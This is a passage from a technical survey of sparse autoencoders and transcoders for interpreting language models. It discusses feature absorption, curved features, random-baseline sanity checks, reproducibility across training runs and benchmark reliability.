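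Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest dictionary reduced the squared error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information, not just representing it more coarsely. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so most of the novelty came from the difference in size.

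In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of another. It decomposed the vectors of 49,152 GPT-2 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

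The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Given descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents, GPT-4o mini chose the latent's correct description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size. This suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones represent separately.

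The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. Almost half of the variance remained unexplained, and a decoder vector can be a sum of familiar directions even if the model also uses the combination as a unit. Leask and colleagues tested only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with smaller dictionaries than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommended trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

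### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the reconstruction error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones, whereas they should gradually eliminate the error if missing features were its only cause.

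Missing features are one plausible source of the linearly predictable half of the reconstruction error, because a linear function can approximately read off a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary. They are a less likely source of the other half, which Engels and colleagues suspect is fundamentally different. Using a search to improve the code for each activation reduced this nonlinear part only very slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause. Predicting it from the reconstructions at earlier layers, using a linear transformation, reduced it by more.

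Some latents fire on a large share of tokens. They might reflect something real that isn't sparse, or they might collect leftovers from many features. The first is possible because an L0 penalty favors using a latent wherever it lowers the squared error by more than the penalty weight, and a property that varies substantially on every token can meet this condition almost everywhere. McDougall and colleagues eliminated these frequent latents with an extra penalty, but whatever the latents reconstructed must then move to other latents or into the error.

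The decoder offset can also include part of a feature that no latent represents, since the autoencoder adds the offset to every reconstruction. In a toy test in *Feature Hedging*, the autoencoder's only latent represented one of two independent features. The offset included the other at strength 0.2, the same as that feature's probability of occurring.

### Curved features

Some properties don't correspond to a single direction. For instance, language models can represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle.

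A circle lies in a plane, so a dictionary could represent it with four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. A day of the week at 51 degrees from the first axis would then activate two latents, at 0.62 and 0.78, giving an L1 norm of 1.4. If that day had its own latent, only that latent would be active and the L1 norm would be 1. Training therefore favours seven separate latents, one per day, for the same reason that it favours absorption.

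Continuous quantities make this worse, because there is no natural number of latents. If $n$ latents sit at evenly spaced points around a unit circle and only one is active at a time, a point halfway between two of them is $180/n$ degrees from the nearest, so its squared error is $\sin^2(180°/n)$. That is 0.19 with seven latents and 0.05 with 14. The same would apply to a model that represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve. One latent might cover lengths around 20 and another lengths around 30, an arrangement researchers call tiling, and a larger dictionary would divide these ranges further.

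In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how dictionaries handle such shapes, known as manifolds. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday gradually changed the model's predictions, so the shapes also affect what the model does.

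Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries of five designs at layer 19 and distinguished three possible outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents jointly represent the shape. On synthetic shapes, low $k$ led to shattering, intermediate $k$ to capture and high $k$ to dilution. The dictionaries for Llama mostly showed dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after their number exceeded the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. For the shape that represents calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that peaked every ten years, following the last digit, and others that depended on the decade.

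A researcher who reads these latents one at a time might never notice the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by how often they fired together or excluded each other, adjusting for how often each fired overall. The groups recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing decoder vectors worked poorly, because latents for neighbouring parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. But the comparison of grouping methods used only the top three latents for each of three shapes, and Bhalla and colleagues call their approach a workaround.

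They also suggest that curvature explains why dictionaries differ between training runs and why steering with one latent can be unreliable, since moving along one direction can push an activation off its curve. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for tiling doesn't by itself show how much of either problem curvature causes.

### Solutions where training can get stuck

In the failures described so far, the training objective favours the wrong latents. Training can also stop at a solution that the objective does not favour. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders together.

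The theory assumes that activations are exact sums of non-negative features along fixed directions. It also assumes that the autoencoder has no offsets, is trained only to reduce reconstruction error, and uses a sparsity rule that either keeps a reading or sets it to zero. Features must be extremely rare, so that inputs with a single feature dominate the loss.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. Once we fix which features activate which latents, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. But changing the encoder and decoder together, or changing which latents respond, can still lead to different solutions.

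They also prove that bad stopping points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that same division and a positive loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss.

Their simplest example has the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and two latents. The first latent has encoder vector $(1, 1)$ and decoder vector $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the second is dead. The dictionary reconstructs both features as $(0.5, 0.5)$, for a total squared error of 1. Two correct latents would have an error of zero, but small changes to the encoder matrix alone or the decoder matrix alone don't reduce the error.

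The same theory offers another explanation for absorption. If one latent can respond to every breed of dog, an encoder can also give one breed its own latent and leave the other breeds to the first latent, and this division can be a partial minimum. This explanation does not require a sparsity penalty, whereas the argument in *A is for Absorption* does.

Zero loss doesn't guarantee the right features. Three latents with decoder vectors $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ can reconstruct the feature $(1, 0)$ as half the first plus half the second, and the feature $(0, 1)$ as half the first plus half the third. None of the three latents matches either feature. A sparsity rule that allows only one active latent would exclude this solution.

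The theorems apply to real dictionaries only loosely. The approximation error is at most $C(n(1 - S))^2$, where $n$ is the number of features, $S$ is the minimum probability that a given feature is absent, and $C$ is the largest possible squared error. If each feature is present with probability $1 - S$, then $n(1 - S)$ is the average number present. Once this average reaches 1, the bound is no better than $C$ and is therefore uninformative. Even Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, with 1,000 features that are each absent 99% of the time, has about ten present at once. Ordinary training also need not get stuck at a partial minimum, because it changes the encoder and decoder together. However, resampling dead latents lowered the final loss of a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect if training had been stuck.

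### Matryoshka autoencoders and other repairs

The best-tested repair for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires several initial groups, each containing the one before, to reconstruct the activation on their own. With group sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the whole dictionary, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

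where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $L_{aux}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Some versions add a sparsity penalty.

In the "short" example, suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent fires on "short", the first group reconstructs $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, with a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the group reconstructs $(0, 0)$ and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the L1 norm of the full code by 0.59, so it increases the total loss unless the L1 penalty is large.

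In a toy hierarchy, a standard autoencoder's general latents stopped firing whenever a specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka version had less absorption and a slightly larger reconstruction error. Its decoder vectors were also less similar to each other, which indicates less composition. *SAEBench* also found lower absorption and weaker reconstruction, but the two studies aren't independent, since Karvonen worked on both.

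However, the small initial groups are themselves dictionaries with too few latents, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* concludes that the design trades one problem for the other. Reweighting the loss terms can improve the balance but eliminates neither problem. Matryoshka dictionaries also failed to capture curved features compactly in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

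Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards known directions. On their synthetic benchmark, a TopK autoencoder recovered 87.6% of the unanchored features with this method, up from 84.9% without it. A Matryoshka autoencoder without anchoring recovered 83.7%, so nesting gave no advantage over TopK there. For real activations, they estimated the known directions from labelled examples, so the method loses some of the appeal of unsupervised learning.

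Other designs build in assumptions about time or geometry. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries that encourage latents to change smoothly from token to token, and others that separate what the context predicts from what is new. Some use subspaces or manifolds instead of single directions as their basic units, and some let a specific latent fire only when its parent does. Each design changes what counts as a unit, and Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore argue that its value depends on whether the new units capture the distinction a researcher wants to study.

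## Tests against known answers, random dictionaries and repeated runs

Researchers could detect absorption because they knew which letter each word starts with. For most latents nobody knows the right answer, so researchers judge dictionaries by their scores for reconstruction, labelling, probing and editing. A good score is evidence that latents match the network's features only if a dictionary whose latents don't match them would score badly. Researchers have checked this using artificial data with known features, dictionaries with random parts and repeated training runs.

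### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with its own random direction. On average, 20 features were active at once. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

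In the easier of two settings, where every feature was equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries also recovered almost none, yet these last three methods all explained about 67% of the variance. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, a dictionary can probably combine 20 to approximate an activation even if none of them is a true feature.

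In the harder setting, some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million, a range closer to what researchers see in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The dictionaries tend to miss rare features because ignoring them barely raises the average squared error, which training tries to minimize. A feature that is 20,000 times rarer than another adds about 20,000 times less to that error.

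Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed number of latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did not stand out in their later tests.

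The planted features were also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 20 features are active with strength 1, their overlaps add up to interference of about 0.45 on a typical inactive feature. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have a reading above 1, the average for an active feature. Even an encoder built from the true directions would often activate the wrong latents. Nobody knows how crowded a language model's features are, so these recovery rates can't be applied to language models.

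### Conditions for recovery

Recovery can be proved, but only under conditions that real activations may not meet. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the loss as they become extremely rare, if the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The three arrows at 120 degrees satisfy the last condition. But a space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $2n$ such directions (the axes and their opposites, for example), so 3,200 features in 100 dimensions can't satisfy it.

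The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) applies only when each data point contains few features and there are at least as many data points as features. The number of features can be unknown, but in that case the theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, which may not be the set the network uses.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses two further conditions. The dictionary's directions must not be too similar, because a little noise can change which of two nearly identical directions the code uses. The encoder must also be expressive enough to close the amortisation gap. Shi and colleagues describe a related theoretical gap between linear maps and sparse search. A single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features,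 whereas a sparse search can succeed with almost linear growth.

The scaling of the data also affects how well training recovers the true directions. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, combining two directions in each example, and then stretched it so that the largest scale factor was 100 times the smallest. The average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84 when they undid the stretching before training, and 0.50 when they didn't. Both versions contain the same information, but after stretching, squared error weights a mistake along the most stretched direction 10,000 times as heavily as one along the least stretched. Nobody knows which scaling is right for a language model.

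### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real activations while keeping some parts at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values and trained only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, they fixed the encoder vectors at random values and trained the thresholds and decoder. In the soft-frozen version, they trained the decoder vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

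If the usual scores measure how well a dictionary has learned the network's features, a fully trained dictionary should easily beat all of these. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of each model. The probing score uses the single best latent for each concept, and the editing score comes from the RAVEL test.

| Dictionary | Gemma 2 2B: explained variance | Probing | Editing | Llama 3 8B: explained variance | Probing | Editing |
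|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

In the labelling test, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each Gemma dictionary and then judged which of 100 passages activated each one. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so this test does penalise latents that fire in random patterns.

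Across both models and an additional Gemma layer, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained dictionaries is therefore a little too strong. The closest baseline also varies from test to test. On Gemma, the frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does much worse on reconstruction and editing. The researchers drew its vectors to vary in the same directions as real activations, so they aren't entirely random.

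The probing scores are high because the Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 latents, enough that some will correlate with a profession or a language by chance.

The editing scores for Llama are weak evidence about any of the dictionaries. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it leaves all the other facts unchanged. One set of JumpReLU dictionaries with frozen decoders explained none of the variance on Llama and did no better than chance at probing, yet scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. The soft-frozen result is more of a challenge on Gemma's middle layer, where trained dictionaries scored well above 0.5.

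That baseline can still learn a good deal. A decoder vector that starts at $(1, 0)$ can turn as far as $(0.8, 0.6)$, which gives it a component of 0.6 in a direction where it had none. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any particular feature, and training can raise this to about 0.6.

Several latents can also combine to approximate one feature. Suppose ten latents have unit decoder vectors, each with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the same feature, and the remaining parts of these vectors are unrelated. If all ten fire equally, the feature parts add up to a length of 6 and the unrelated parts to only about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the feature. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.

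Korznikov and colleagues are right that hardly any single latent in this baseline could closely match a feature. They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves each decoder vector a component of at most 0.31 in a new direction. Explained variance on Gemma fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The baseline can evidently reach these probing and editing scores without decoder vectors that point along features.

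One possible defence is that dictionaries represent concepts with groups of latents. To test this, the researchers let the probing classifier use five latents, and the trained dictionaries still beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. But the results on Gemma's middle layer give the defence some support. When the classifier could use more latents, the BatchTopK dictionary's lead over each of the three baselines in the table grew, and its lead over the soft-frozen version rose from 0.06 to 0.13.

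These tests barely separate trained dictionaries from random ones, so their scores are weak evidence for or against a dictionary having found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. The evidence for a particular latent, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, comes from targeted tests of when it fires and what it does, so weak average scores don't undermine it.

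### Dictionaries for random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues did this with a one-layer transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. They also tested a trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

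Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each dictionary, and the descriptions were scored with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while those from the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider.

A random transformer still starts from the same vector every time it sees a given token, so a dictionary can learn single-token latents like those Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled model. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Latents in randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

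So training does affect what a dictionary finds, even when the effect doesn't show in the average labelling score. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen and others, in which dictionaries extracted meaningful board structure much better from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because words already have sparse, meaningful structure before the network processes them.

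### Repeated runs

If a latent matches a feature of the network, we would expect it to reappear when someone retrains the dictionary with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). According to Chanin, they found that runs differing only in their seed shared about 30% of their latents.

Their definition of a shared latent is strict. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explains that they pair the latents of two dictionaries once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are above 0.7.

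Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder vectors. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent in one dictionary had a match above 0.7 in about 75% of the others, but most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, so the figure depends on the setup as well as the definition.

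Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the unstable latents still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

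Stable and unstable latents also tended to respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary spans the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose one run learns the three axes $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and another learns $(0.67, 0.67, -0.33)$, $(-0.33, 0.67, 0.67)$ and $(0.67, -0.33, 0.67)$. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no vector in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so all three latents would count as missing.

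Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this. The decoder vectors of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer effective dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main directions of the unstable vectors in one run also captured much of their variation in other runs. Some agreement between runs is expected, because the unstable vectors still filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in evenly spread vectors. Further evidence is that a classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked nearly as well on another.

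The researchers also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. But the extra training made some latents less stable, which suggests unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

A latent that reappears across runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it may still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss, so training can produce the same absorbed latent repeatedly. Latents for single tokens could also recur in dictionaries trained on a random transformer, since the tokens are the same in every run.

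### More training data

More data makes dictionaries more reproducible, even after most of their scores have stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. With 25 million, the reconstructions already recovered about as much of the model's loss as the references did. Probing scores changed little, and labelling scores did not consistently improve with more data.

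| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The stricter "shared" columns use Paulo and Belrose's definition. Even when a latent has the same partner in both pairings, the two can be a poor match. For example, one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, but its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

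These figures measure agreement with a dictionary trained on more data, not agreement between random seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same index number. With so many latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently, so the runs may have shared a starting point. Dictionaries with different starting points might agree less.

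Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, training on a fixed fraction of it gives the same dictionary as training on all of it. But the theorem assumes that the objective has only one best set of directions, apart from their order, and that training finds it. The results on splitting, absorption and repeated runs are reasons to doubt both assumptions. More data can remove sampling error, but training can still produce different dictionaries if several are equally good under the objective.

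### How reliable the benchmarks are

Benchmark scores also vary between runs on the same dictionary. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread, he calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is likely to be real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
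|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.76 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ablating 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ablating 50 latents | 0.09 | 0.083 |

A metric with low noise may still fail to distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished differences between the variants from differences between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including the original one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best for each random start.

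He then trained 35 dictionaries on artificial data with 16,384 planted features and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the features. Probing tracked recovery fairly well for features that the dictionaries were large enough to represent, with rank correlations of 0.70 using one latent and 0.76 using four. With 16 latents, nearly every dictionary exceeded 99% accuracy on these features, although the dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR did much worse, and with its usual setting of ten ablated latents, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than one built from the true features.

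Chanin's result is compatible with the high probing scores of random dictionaries, because a test can rank trained dictionaries in roughly the right order and still give a random one a high score. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend training their frozen baselines alongside any new design, preferably with several seeds, and comparing the gap on each metric separately. Repetition matters because some gaps are small. On Gemma, their fully trained dictionary beat the frozen decoder by only 0.03 on one-latent probing, less than the 0.035 that Chanin's estimate would require to tell two single scores apart.

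## Transcoders: sparse replacements for a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but not the computation that produced it. This is a problem at an MLP layer. One dictionary can decompose the layer's input and another its output, but the input latents affect the output latents through the layer's neurons. A latent usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function.

The effect of one latent on another therefore changes with the input. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ is the strength of a feature for Polish surnames and $q$ is the strength of a feature for text in brackets. Outside brackets, where $q = 0$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the neuron's output at 0. Inside brackets, where $q = 1$, the same increase raises the output from 0.5 to 0.6. With thousands of such neurons, the connection between two latents can differ on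 every token.

Ablation and gradients measure the connection on one prompt at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that such a measurement might show that the Polish surname latent activates some later latent, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other texts.

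### Learning the layer's function

A transcoder learns what the whole layer does. It reads the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The loss differs from a standard sparse autoencoder's only in its target, and newer transcoders, like newer sparse autoencoders, replace the L1 penalty with TopK or JumpReLU. A latent's encoder vector is a direction in the layer's input and its decoder vector is a direction in the layer's output, so the two need not be similar. For example, a latent might detect a surname in the input and add a vector to the output that makes a citation more likely.

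A transcoder is a ReLU network with the same form as the original transformer's MLP layer, but much wider. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses Qwen3 transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, people can interpret a transcoder's units because of its sparsity constraint, which the MLP layer lacks. Only a few units fire on each token, so we can list them and follow what each one does.

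### Connections that do not depend on the input

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the connection between two latents has a simple form. When latent $i$ in an earlier layer fires with activation $z_i$, it adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder vector. A latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. Since the stream is a sum, this reading is also a sum, and latent $i$ directly contributes

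$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

For example, suppose the earlier latent has the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of 2, and the later latent has the encoder vector $(1, 0)$. The dot product is 0.6, so the contribution is 1.2. On another token, where the earlier latent's activation is 0.5, the contribution is 0.3. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product doesn't, because it depends only on the trained weights.

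This fixed dot product describes how strongly one latent affects another, but it doesn't determine whether the later latent fires. If the later latent's offset is −1, the earlier latent contributes 1.2 and nothing else contributes, the reading is 0.2 and the later latent fires. If a third latent contributes −0.5, the reading is −0.3 and the later latent stays off. A large dot product may also be irrelevant in practice, because the two latents may never be active in the same text.

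The same calculation works for tokens. The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's starting vector shows which tokens would directly activate the latent. For one latent in GPT-2's first layer, Dunefsky and his co-authors found that the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text, they could guess from these tokens that the latent detected mostly Polish surnames.

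Attention adds two factors. A head multiplies what it reads at another position by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and by an attention weight $a$ that depends on the input. The contribution becomes

$$a\, z_i \,(W_{OV}\, d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the matrix in our example swaps the two coordinates, it turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the dot product with $(1, 0)$ is 0.8. An attention weight of 0.5 then gives a contribution of 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. The attention weight is an input to the formula, so the formula doesn't explain why the head attended to that position.

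Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each MLP layer, which includes dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. If that number is 4, the direct contribution of 1.2 becomes 0.3. Every contribution on that token is divided by the same number, so their proportions don't change, but their sizes can't be read from the weights alone. Finally, a transcoder never predicts the layer's output perfectly, and no latent accounts for the part it misses.

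### The studies of 2024

Anthropic researchers and others had already suggested predicting a layer's output from its input, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to test the idea thoroughly. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and compared them with sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same MLP layers. At a given L0, the transcoders preserved each model's predictions at least as well as the autoencoders did. The researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for the autoencoders, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

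In a blind comparison, researchers read the examples that most strongly activated each of 50 latents from a Pythia transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the same layer's input. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. Of the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the autoencoder seemed to detect one token regardless of context.

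To test whether connections alone could reveal what a latent does, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied several GPT-2 latents without looking at any text that activated them. One latent, in the ninth of twelve layers, received strong contributions from semicolon latents at its own position and, through attention, from latents for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier positions. They guessed that it fired on semicolons between citations in brackets, and the text that activated it confirmed this.

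Their longest case study was of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had already found that MLP 10, the second-to-last MLP layer, was important for this. The new study used 100 versions of the prompt, one for each two-digit ending. In these, some latents in MLP 10 fired on starting years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years after that range. An attention head in the previous layer passed them the information about the starting year.

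They then kept only the $k$ latents whose activations varied most across the prompts, and did the same with the layer's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved the behaviour better, and a handful recovered most of it. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original model. Ranking by variance was a crude way to choose neurons, so the test is stronger evidence that a few latents suffice than that a few neurons can't.

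*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* independently developed the same method, also on GPT-2 Small. It combined transcoders with autoencoders for the token embeddings and attention outputs, so that every connection between active latents is exactly linear given the attention weights.

One of its examples is a latent that is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket latent in the first layer activates it through a single attention head, and a closing-bracket latent suppresses it through the same head. In a test string with nested brackets, just after an inner bracket closed, the main positive contribution was 314% of the latent's final activation, because negative contributions cancelled most of the positive one.

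The study also broke down the attention scores. Each score depends on two positions, so it is a sum over pairs of latents, one at each position. When GPT-2 repeats "WebM", the head that copies the "M" attends to the earlier "M" largely because a latent for "Web" at the current position matches a latent for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one.

These methods later became the basis of attribution graphs, which Anthropic (2025) used to trace computations in much larger models.

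### Skip transcoders

Some simple functions are hard to copy with only a few active latents. Suppose a layer in a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream subtracts a tenth of its input, $-0.1x$, as part of its computation. If 32 latents are active, the transcoder's output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 32 directions, while $-0.1x$ responds along all 768. The transcoder would need hundreds of active latents to copy this operation.

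Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

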